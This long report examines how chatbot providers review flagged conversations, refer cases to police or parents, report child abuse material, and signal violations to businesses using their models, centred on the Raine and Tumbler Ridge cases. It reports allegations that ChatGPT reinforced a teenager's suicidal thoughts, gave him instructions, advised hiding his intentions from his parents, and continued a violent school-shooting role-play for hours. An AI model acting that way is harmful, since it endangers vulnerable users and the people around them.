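Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for several months. Matthew and Maria Raine, his parents, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in San Francisco that August. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Chinese and Russian actors*, his parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thoughts, gave him detailed instructions and advised him on how to hide his intentions from them.

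The complaint in Raine v. OpenAI also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The family says the flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI neither stopped the conversations nor alerted anyone.

OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had a history of suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that he had broken ChatGPT's terms of use by getting around the safeguards. At that stage, the court had not tested either side's account at trial.

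If the family's figures are correct, the software detected the danger many times and the failure came afterward. In August 2025 OpenAI said that people reviewed threats to others. For self-harm, it described supportive replies, blocked responses and referrals to crisis lines, and said it did not refer such cases to the police. In such a system, each message might prompt another suggestion to call a helpline without anyone seeing that the user had already received dozens. So even if OpenAI directed Adam to help more than 100 times, as it says, that could support the family's case for human review.

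A rule that covered the whole account could have caught the rise in flags. For example, the software could send an account to a human reviewer when its self-harm flags triple within a month. Reviewers couldn't read the conversations of everyone who shows signs of suicidal planning, but far fewer people would meet that condition. The reviewer would also need to read the model's recent replies. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, so ChatGPT might offer a helpline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later.

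OpenAI has since added human review for some users in acute distress, including teenagers whose parents have linked accounts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

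Most flags should lead to no action, but a team still needs a way to check the flags it doesn't act on. It should record whether a person dismissed each one, software dismissed it or nobody looked at it. A second reviewer could then read a random sample from each group. Five dismissals on one account should also prompt another look, since five reviewers may each have seen only a small part of the problem.

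### How reliable are the reviewers?

Reviewers can disagree even when they have the same information. A provider can measure this by giving some cases to two people who can't see each other's decisions, but the simple rate of agreement is misleading when most cases are harmless. If two reviewers each dismissed 90 per cent of cases at random, both would dismiss 81 per cent and both would act on 1 per cent, so they would agree 82 per cent of the time.

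Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for this. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, then:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

If the two reviewers agree on 90 per cent of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is less than half of the possible improvement over chance. A manager who saw only the 90 per cent figure would probably think they were doing much better.

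Detailed guidance with examples should help. WeProtect Global Alliance's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material* introduces guidelines that Google wrote to make manual review more consistent across the industry. Google already offered partners tools for deciding which files to examine first, but saw a gap in the resources for judging those files. Such guidelines are easier to write for images than for the courthouse question, whose answer depends on the person's history.

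Agreement can also be a bad sign if both reviewers are copying the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right category for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists also fell, from 82 to 46 per cent.

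Content reviewers do different work from radiologists, so the effect may not be the same size. But they also make quick judgements with a machine's score in front of them, often with less training. A provider could show only the category of suspected harm at first, and reveal the score after the reviewer has made a provisional decision. It could also add test cases with misleading scores to the queue to see which reviewers notice. Neither precaution would work well if managers penalised reviewers for disagreeing with the classifier or taking too long.

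### What the work does to reviewers

Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 content moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024) and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing material more often also reported more distress and more secondary trauma (trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering). The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't prove that the material caused the symptoms, though that is the most natural explanation. It may also have missed moderators who had already quit because of the material.

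Better classifiers don't necessarily reduce this exposure. Suppose a reviewer used to see 200 images a day, 50 of them abusive. If OpenAI's new image classifier performed as well as it did in the company's tests, it would cut the queue to 104 images, which would still include about 50 abusive ones. If the employer then brought the workload back up to 200 images, the reviewer would see about 96 abusive images a day, nearly twice as many as before. A team that adopts a more precise classifier should therefore limit how many abusive images each person sees, as well as their total workload.

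Changing how images look can reduce their emotional impact on reviewers. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested this in a working review operation. Showing images in grayscale significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease got better results with interactive blurring, which lets reviewers reveal only as much of an image as they need. It reduced the emotional impact on online workers without making them slower or less accurate. Both studies give teams good reason to offer these options, but neither followed workers over years.

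Blurring offers little help with text, which makes up much of the work at a chatbot company. Instead, a model could summarise a violent fantasy in one dry sentence and let the reviewer open the original only if the decision depends on its wording. Anthropic's tests suggest that such summaries are usually accurate, but they didn't measure whether reviewers felt better. A summary may omit the detail that distinguishes a real plan from a story, so someone should still read the relevant messages before a ban or referral.

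Rotation moves people between distressing queues and easier ones, such as spam. Spence and colleagues didn't test rotation, but their results suggest that less frequent exposure should help. Rotation also exposes more people to distressing material and may make decisions less consistent, because a reviewer who spends one week in four on suicide cases gets less practice at judging them. Smaller companies may need advice on these choices more than OpenAI does. According to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, OpenAI's new guide for developers includes recommendations on protecting reviewers of sensitive content.

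## When is a case reported to police, family or child protection bodies?

Providers tell only the user about most warnings and bans. In a few cases they also tell someone outside the company, such as the police or a parent. Public argument about these decisions has centred on a former student's attack on the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

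### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff then reviewed it and considered both a ban and a referral to the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account that month but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

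Most of the public detail about that decision comes from the Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the newspaper's first report, Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some feared real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it considered alerting the authorities.

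Van Rootselaar later used a second account. OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that she then killed five students and an educational assistant at the school before shooting herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

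Two weeks later Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said that if OpenAI discovered the same account under its current rules, it would refer it to the police. In April Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

Relatives and survivors filed seven lawsuits in California that month, and school staff and students filed another 30 in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended a referral, and that company leaders vetoed it to protect OpenAI's reputation. The plaintiffs also say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs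 officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that OpenAI's investigators report to him. In the remarks the article quotes, Kwon doesn't address whether safety staff had recommended a referral.

British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. According to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026), the province wants the company to pay for a new school, submit its safety practices to independent checks and hand over the attacker's conversations. OpenAI has given the conversations to the RCMP, but they are not public.

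OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases because the witnesses and records are there. A ruling on that argument would settle where the trials take place, but not whether OpenAI should have called the police.

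### Which part of the system failed?

The software flagged the account in June 2025 and people read the messages, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed what happened next, although it might help with other users. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence.

It is harder to judge whether the reviewers lacked context. They could read what Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT, but they couldn't see what she did elsewhere. She had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI argued in its court filings that the actual shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. People in any of those institutions might have known something that would have made the messages more alarming. A provider can't search their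 records, and shouldn't be able to. The police can check some of them, which is a good reason to refer some cases that look ambiguous to the company.

The conversations are not public, so outsiders can't tell how ambiguous this case was. If Van Rootselaar named a school and a weapon, reviewers may have misapplied a reasonable threshold. If she wrote only general fantasies, the employees who wanted to call the police were relying on a suspicion that turned out to be right, and they may have been just as worried about other users who never hurt anyone.

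The confirmed facts suggest most clearly that the threshold was the problem. OpenAI says the same messages would lead to a referral under its newer criteria. That claim deserves some caution, because anyone who re-examines the account now knows what its owner did. But the old test had an obvious weakness in this case. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, even someone who knew in June 2025 when the attack would happen could have concluded that it wasn't imminent.

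OpenAI also failed to link the user's second account to the banned one. After a ban, a provider can't monitor that person until they return under an account it recognises. If OpenAI had linked the accounts, a reviewer could have read any new violent messages with the earlier ban in mind. It is unclear from the public record whether there were any such messages.

### How OpenAI's rule changed

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI said it might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026 OpenAI still required an imminent and credible risk before referring a case. The main difference was that it no longer required the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

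OpenAI had loosened its criteria before it published them in April. O'Leary described the same flexibility in her February letter and said that work with outside experts on the criteria had begun several months earlier. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and reported that the company had not answered similar questions. The shooting happened sixteen days before O'Leary's letter, so if her timing is right, OpenAI was probably revising its criteria before the shooting. It apparently didn't apply the new criteria to this old ban in time, even though the account would have met them.

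A provider that lowers its threshold should therefore review recent cases that fell just short of the old one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted a broader review in March, in which OpenAI would re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP. Such a review would also show how many decisions the new criteria change, since staff would be judging the same cases under both rules.

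On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will refuse to reconstruct them, including how the attackers got their weapons. When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that could be misused, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI did not define those signs and said it was still working out how to recognise them reliably.

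These limits have an advantage over referrals because they do little harm to innocent users. A history student gets a vaguer answer, and no stranger has to read the conversation. But if the person is planning an attack, a vaguer answer doesn't warn the intended victims.

### What a count of referrals can show

Before the change, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the Indian newspaper Mint's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report. In summer 2025, staff from several departments reportedly met and discussed about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigations team wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, argued for more privacy.

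OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number. The two figures come from different sources, which may not have counted the same things. But the gap is so large that referrals have very probably increased, though that doesn't show that the decisions have improved.

Suppose that 100 users of a hypothetical service are planning serious violence during one quarter. The number of referrals could rise from 5 to 200 in very different ways:

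| | Old rule | New rule, applied well | New rule, applied badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Real plans among them | 4 | 60 | 10 |
| Precision | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Recall | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| People wrongly reported | 1 | 140 | 190 |

A total of 200 is consistent with either version of the new rule. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know what the police found and how many cases investigators examined but did not refer. They would also need the number of users, because a growing service will make more referrals even if its staff judge cases as before. OpenAI has promised some data in its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027.

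Even knowing the outcome would leave some doubt. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented an attack, or the person may never have planned one.

OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo reports that the company supported this with links to two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. If those dates are right, the police arrested him around 20 June, so the referral came before the third quarter and can't be one of the 200. The other story is about cyberstalking in Florida, which can be a serious crime but isn't obviously a violent plot.

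### Should providers report more cases?

OpenAI handled two cases discussed at the 2025 meeting differently. It had contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting, but it did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. According to Mint, ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours, and the teenager uploaded a map of his school, pictures of himself with a gun, and photographs of students he wanted to imagine killing.

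The employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by the Texan since then. That is at most weak evidence for OpenAI's decision, because one good outcome doesn't show how great the risk was at the time. He had supplied possible targets and a means, though apparently no date. Under the newer criteria, a missing date would not rule out a referral. That seems right, because someone who photographs himself with a gun and maps a building has gone further than someone who only describes a fantasy.

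One argument for a lower threshold is that earlier reports give police more options. If a provider waits until violence is days away, police may have no choice but to confront the person. Months earlier, they could talk to the family or school and check whether the person has access to guns. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, adds that using a chatbot is different from searching Google for where to buy a gun, because the chatbot can help with the planning. If someone has spent hours rehearsing an attack with ChatGPT, OpenAI has a stronger duty to act than a company that only carried an email.

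Most people who say violent things never attack anyone. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, or one in 10 million, were planning an attack. If OpenAI's investigators found all 80 but also misjudged one user in 100,000, they would wrongly report 8,000 people, and only about 1 per cent of referrals would concern someone planning an attack. Investigators who read the history of each case might do much better, and the police could check a report against their own records before visiting anyone. But each false report would still take up police time, and the person named in it might stay on file.

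A police visit can also cause harm. At the 2025 meeting, OpenAI said that officers arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family. Officers who expect an armed suspect may also arrive frightened and ready to use force. For some teenagers, calling a parent would do more good than calling the police. But a provider can't assume that a parent is safe to contact, and the parent may also be in danger, since Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and stepbrother.

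Someone could also type threats into a flatmate's unlocked laptop to make the provider call the police on the flatmate. This would resemble the hoax emergency calls that send armed officers to a victim's home, and it would be easier if referrals required fewer details. A reviewer can check for unfamiliar devices, but that wouldn't catch a person using the victim's own computer. A long, consistent history is harder to fake than a single evening of threats, so reviewers should be more hesitant to refer a case when the threats appear suddenly.

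Fear of being reported may also stop people from seeking help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor, and a good answer could persuade him to see one. If he thinks his messages might bring the police, he may keep quiet or use a model on his own computer, where no provider can see what he writes. How many people would react this way is uncertain. A provider could reduce this fear by explaining publicly that violent thoughts alone don't lead to a referral, though a very detailed explanation would help people avoid detection.

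In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a column on the shooting, Geist (2026) argues against requiring providers to report more. If chatbot companies had to tell the police about suspicious messages, he says, the same standard would presumably apply to text messages, emails and documents stored online. He thinks governments should first require companies to publish their escalation standards and yearly totals of their disclosures. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

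His objection is stronger against a broad legal duty than against a company that lowers its own reporting threshold. A chatbot, unlike an email service, writes half of the correspondence, and OpenAI already flags violent conversations and has people read them. Judging a company by whether it followed its process can also miss flaws in the rule itself. OpenAI could have followed its June 2025 rule perfectly, yet it now says that a better rule would have led it to call the police.

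A sensible compromise would relax the imminence requirement when there is evidence of preparation, such as a weapon, a map or attempts to locate a victim. Without such evidence, a provider could end the conversation and watch for further warning signs instead of contacting the police.

### What other companies' rules say

OpenAI's referral rules are easier to examine because Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. In February 2026, Solomon said the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their escalation rules but intended to, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

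Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to disclose information when it decides this is necessary for someone's health or safety. Google's policy on government requests has allowed disclosure when the company reasonably believes it can prevent death or serious physical harm. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, these policies permit disclosure without specifying when staff should disclose. A reviewer couldn't use either one to determine whether Van Rootselaar's messages called for a referral.

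So the same conversation could lead to a police visit on one chatbot and to a ban, or nothing, on another. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, has called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Such rules would remove some of the inconsistency, but a badly chosen threshold would then affect every company's users.

### What the police receive

To make a referral useful, the provider should identify the user as far as it can, give a likely location and explain why the case seems urgent. It should also state what it doesn't know, such as whether someone else could have written the messages.

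The Brazilian farmer's defence lawyer claims that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could greatly change how the queries read. If a model sets up a violent scene and asks the user what happens next, the user's answer may read like a confession on its own. The replies could also make a case look worse, for example if the model tried several times to change the subject and the user kept returning to a real person. A provider that refers a case should normally include both sides of the relevant exchange and leave out unrelated conversations.

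The information may also pass through several organizations. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. This route might be fast enough for a plan that develops over two months, but not for an attack planned for the same evening. In her February letter, O'Leary agreed to set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police.

Investigators can also ask a provider for information. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. The totals don't show how many followed a referral from OpenAI.

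### When the user is the person in danger

If a user seems suicidal, OpenAI first offers voluntary help. ChatGPT is trained to suggest the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. In the most serious cases, it urges the user to seek emergency help. This protects privacy but relies on the user to make contact.

OpenAI may notify a parent when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. Software looks for these signs, and trained reviewers check the case before an alert goes out by email, text message or phone notification. Parents can't read the conversations and get only the information they need to keep their child safe. According to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*, the alerts also cover behaviour that may point to an eating disorder. Since July 2026, parents have also received an alert when OpenAI deactivates their teenager's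 account over violence, and the company is working on one for temporary pauses.

All of this requires the parent and the teenager to have linked their accounts. OpenAI can estimate from someone's behaviour that they are under 18 and give them the more restricted teen version, but that doesn't tell it who their parents are. The late and missing alerts that Common Sense Media found, as reported by CNA, may have different causes. A late alert suggests that human review took too long or that the software needed many messages to detect a problem. If no alert arrives, the software may have missed the conversation, or a reviewer may have decided that it wasn't serious enough.

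Some teenagers are in distress because of what a parent has done to them. Alerting that parent could put them in more danger, so reviewers should look for signs of abuse at home before sending an alert. The teenager may have mentioned a teacher or another relative in the conversation, but an alert system built around linked parents gives reviewers no obvious way to contact that person.

The equivalent for adults is the trusted contact feature, which OpenAI first raised as an idea in August 2025. Users choose someone they trust and consent in advance, which avoids the main objection to calling a relative without permission. But the most isolated users may have nobody to nominate, and a contact chosen earlier could be an ex-partner whose departure caused the crisis.

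It is less clear what happens when none of this is enough. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month Altman said that if OpenAI couldn't reach a suicidal teenager's parents, it would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI described police referrals only for harm to others, and neither repeated nor withdrew the August statement, so the policy probably still holds for adults.

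There are good reasons to keep the police out of most cases of suicide risk. Suicidal thoughts are not a crime, and fear of a police visit could stop people from mentioning them. These reasons are much weaker when someone says they have just taken an overdose. A person who is losing consciousness may be unable to call a helpline, and a trusted contact may be asleep or hours away. Someone who plans to kill a partner and then themselves is also a danger to another person, so the rule for violence should apply.

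### Reporting child sexual abuse material

Providers have much less discretion over child sexual abuse material, because US federal law requires online service providers to report apparent instances to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This non-profit runs the CyberTipline, the central US channel for such reports, and makes them available to the police.

Once a provider has actual knowledge of facts that point to an apparent offence, it must report them as soon as reasonably possible. It doesn't need to be certain that the image is illegal or that a child is in immediate danger. The law doesn't require providers to search for this material, so a company that doesn't look for it would have little to report. Since 2024 the duty has also covered apparent child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children.

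The law lets the provider decide much of what a report contains. A report can include details that help identify the user, such as an email or internet address, as well as the time of the upload, the file itself and the surrounding messages. For a chatbot, the messages may show whether the user uploaded an existing image, tried to create one or described abuse they had suffered. The legal definition of the material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. A written request for such an image contains no image, so it may break a provider's rules without clearly triggering this part of the duty to report.

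OpenAI sent 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That averages about 63,000 reports a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals it claims for the third quarter. An abusive image can be strong evidence by itself, whereas a violent message usually leaves a reviewer guessing what the writer will do. Staff sending a CyberTipline report also don't have to decide whether harm is imminent or which police force to call. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT users are 300 times as likely to be involved in child abuse as in planned violence.

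As with police referrals, a rise in reports could mean that more people are trying to abuse the service, that the service has more users, or that OpenAI has become better at detecting the material. NCMEC and the police also need to find the reports that might lead to a child who needs rescuing.

AI-generated images make this harder because investigators could spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist. The classifier OpenAI released in November 2026 includes a signal that an image may be AI-generated. Kumari reports that OpenAI calls it the first widely available classifier of its kind to do so. The signal could help investigators decide which reports to examine first, but they shouldn't use it to dismiss a report, because police might stop looking for a real child if the classifier wrongly labelled a photograph as AI-generated.

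## What can a business see when it uses another company's model?

A hypothetical homework app has 40,000 pupils and sends all their questions to a provider through one account. In one week the provider's classifiers flag 30 questions about making poison gas, and the provider emails the app's owners a warning.

The provider can read the questions but often can't tell who asked them. If every request carries only the app's account, the provider can't easily tell whether 30 similar questions came from one pupil who kept rewording a request after the model refused it, which would be worrying, or from 30 pupils whose teacher set an essay on the First World War.

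The app's owners, the deployer here, know each pupil's name, school and class, and could call the teacher. But they don't know which questions the provider flagged or how its classifiers scored them, so they may have to search 40,000 accounts for a problem the email describes in a few words. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer with thousands of users asked for help with a similar warning. The developer hadn't been screening every message because doing so slowed the app down, and thought finding and fixing the problem might take more than 14 days.

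### When a cloud company runs the model

Many businesses get their model from a cloud company instead of the company that made it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure and says OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts and responses there. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through Amazon Bedrock. AWS says the models' makers can't see Bedrock's logs or its customers' prompts.

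This protects customers' privacy, but it also divides the evidence further. If OpenAI banned a man from ChatGPT and he continued the same activity through an app hosted on Azure, OpenAI wouldn't see his new messages, so it couldn't connect them with the ban. Microsoft would see the messages but wouldn't know about the ban unless OpenAI told it.

Which company checks the traffic to Anthropic's models depends on where the business bought access. If it bought access directly, Anthropic handles the traffic and includes some of it when it runs Clio for safety. On Bedrock, AWS does the checking. It explains in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it temporarily keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for automated checks, and that its staff may review what the classifiers flag. In an earlier version of the page, AWS said that no person would review any customer's inputs or outputs. A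 business that repeated this in its privacy notice would now have to correct it if it used either model.

### Scores, errors and dashboards

Deployers can get some safety signals of their own from a moderation endpoint, a service that takes text or images from their software and scores them for harmful content. OpenAI offers a free one, which returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or self-harm. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not to block content automatically.

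The homework app could send each question to the endpoint first and forward it to the model only if the score was low. This keeps harmful questions away from the model, but every pupil waits a little longer. Or the app could request scores along with the model's answer, which saves a separate request, but the model will already have processed the question. If the app also displays the answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the pupil could have read the whole answer. In *New feature*, another forum post, a developer complains that scores delivered this way don't protect a business from OpenAI's own enforcement.

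A request with a low score may still concern the provider. None of the 13 categories is specifically about chemical or biological weapons, and the closest ones cover advice on illegal acts in general. OpenAI separately sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and may restrict users whose biology or chemistry questions look suspicious. The app's owners could therefore receive a warning even if they screened every question and found nothing.

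Some zeros also mean that the endpoint didn't check that category. Seven of the 13 categories work only on text, and an image sent without text automatically scores 0 in them. If a pupil sent only a photo of a handwritten question about poison gas, the photo would score 0 for illegal advice. The app would have to convert the handwriting to text before checking it.

The endpoint's accuracy varies considerably by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content but 0.747 for illegal advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024 on public data. Harmful messages are probably rarer among pupils' homework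 questions than in a test set, so a larger share of the app's flags would be false.

A business can sometimes learn more from an error than from a score. *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025) explains which data Azure keeps. In a comment below the post, a customer reproduces the error from a blocked prompt. The error showed that the filter had found violence of medium severity, rated the prompt safe for hate, sexual content and self-harm, and detected no attempt to break the model's safeguards. The customer had switched on logging but couldn't find any record of the filter's decisions. If a business's app discards the error and shows users only "something went wrong", the business may lose its only explanation of the block.

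OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. A team that counted every flagged answer as a failure would therefore investigate some appropriate refusals.

Microsoft also collects some of these signals into a dashboard that shows Azure customers how the content filter is working on their traffic and which end users may be abusive (Qiyang, 2024, *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*). Microsoft says the dashboard can pick out those users only if the business identifies them in its requests. Microsoft's healthcare agent service gives the customer more control. It logs problematic prompts and blocks a user who sends several in a short period, and the customer can see the prompts and unblock the user. This works well for a hospital, whose staff can tell a patient describing an injury from someone making threats.

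Some businesses give their employees ChatGPT accounts instead of building a product. Only an owner of a ChatGPT workspace can have its misalignment alerts from OpenAI sent to a central system. Alerts for software that uses the API must be set up separately for each project, so an employer that set up only some of these alerts could think it was monitoring everything. An alert from an API project gives a general category of concern and the identifiers of the request and response, but no transcript. OpenAI warns that the alerts aren't a complete audit history, so the employer needs its own records to find out what an AI agent did.

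### Telling the provider which user it was

The homework app could avoid much of the confusion by sending an end-user identifier, a code that stands for one pupil, with each question. The provider could then tell whether 30 flags came from one pupil or 30 different pupils, without learning any names.

Identifiers can also limit how many people lose access when a provider enforces its rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if a business sends no identifiers, but if the business does send them, it may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one pupil's requests through the homework app could cut off all 40,000 pupils.

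The business can also use the identifier to investigate. OpenAI's *Safety*, a technical reference, describes a "safety case" that a business can retrieve. It contains the time, an identifier for whoever the notice concerns, whether the notice is a warning or a deactivation, and sometimes a reason. It doesn't include the messages or the classifier scores, so the app's owners would have to match the identifier to a pupil and then read that pupil's questions in their own log.

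Practical mistakes can make identifiers useless. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so if an app sends them with text requests but not with image requests, the image requests have none. Apps that work without a login can send a code for each session, but a pupil may then get a new code on every visit. Some businesses route their requests through an intermediary, such as Vercel's, which has its own setting for passing the identifier on.

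If the app made its codes by hashing email addresses, as OpenAI suggests, someone who obtained the codes could hash a list of pupils' addresses the same way and look for matches. A random code kept in the app's database would be safer. The app's owners would also have to keep that code for a while after a pupil closed their account, or they couldn't trace a later notice to the pupil.

Blocking one identifier is much fairer than blocking an entire business, but a mistaken block can still be hard to correct. OpenAI says that it blocks an identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation, and that it can't currently unblock one. It also expects the business to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If OpenAI blocked a pupil by mistake, the app could restore access only by giving the pupil a new code, which would look like evasion. The app's owners should agree this with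 OpenAI before issuing the code.

### How Azure warns and suspends a customer

If the homework app ran on Azure, all 30 flagged questions would count towards Microsoft's score for the business's pattern of use. A pupil's repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards would raise the score further, even though the intent would be the pupil's, not the business's.

Microsoft then checks whether its software was right. It may take a sample of the flagged prompts and responses, which another AI model reviews by default. An authorised employee may review the material if that model is unavailable or isn't confident enough in a complex case. A person or a capable model might detect the references to Ypres and 1915, but because the review covers only a sample, neither would necessarily review all 30 questions.

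If the review confirms enough abuse to cross Microsoft's threshold, Microsoft emails the customer. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the behaviour and prevent it from happening again. The app's owners could send Microsoft the essay title and the number of pupils involved. If one pupil was responsible, they could suspend that pupil's access and add a check for similar questions. If they did nothing, Microsoft could suspend or end the app's access.

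The customer may still have trouble working out what went wrong. A copy of one Microsoft notice, *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, refers the customer to a list of the offending resources (the customer's own installations of the service) and the action taken on them. The list would help a business with five products find the right one, but it wouldn't identify the pupil.

A block can also last longer than the customer expects. Le (2026), who was using free credits for startups, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Azure had reported suspicious activity after a single run. Le deleted the deployed models but still couldn't deploy another one several days later. A Microsoft moderator said the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource. Le's post doesn't establish whether the block was justified, but it shows that removing the suspected cause may not restore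 service.

Microsoft lets some customers switch off human review because their data is highly sensitive, though it warns that detection may then be less accurate. Automated checks may continue while the system processes each request, and the customer can still lose access. If that happens, Microsoft may ask the customer to switch human review back on to reduce the risk of further restrictions.

The homework company could reasonably opt out of human review to keep strangers from reading children's messages. But it would lose the chance that a Microsoft employee would recognise a history essay. Microsoft would also have no stored prompts to re-examine if the app's owners disputed a notice, so the case would depend almost entirely on the app's own records.

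The main services differ in how they inform a business and how long it has to respond:

| | OpenAI's API | Microsoft Azure | AWS Bedrock, including Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model's maker see the prompts? | Yes, because OpenAI runs the service | No | No |
| Example of a signal in a blocked request | An error code for suspected cyber misuse | An error with the category and severity of harm | An error when an image appears to be CSAM |
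| How the business hears of a suspected violation | Email | Email | Email to the address on the AWS account |
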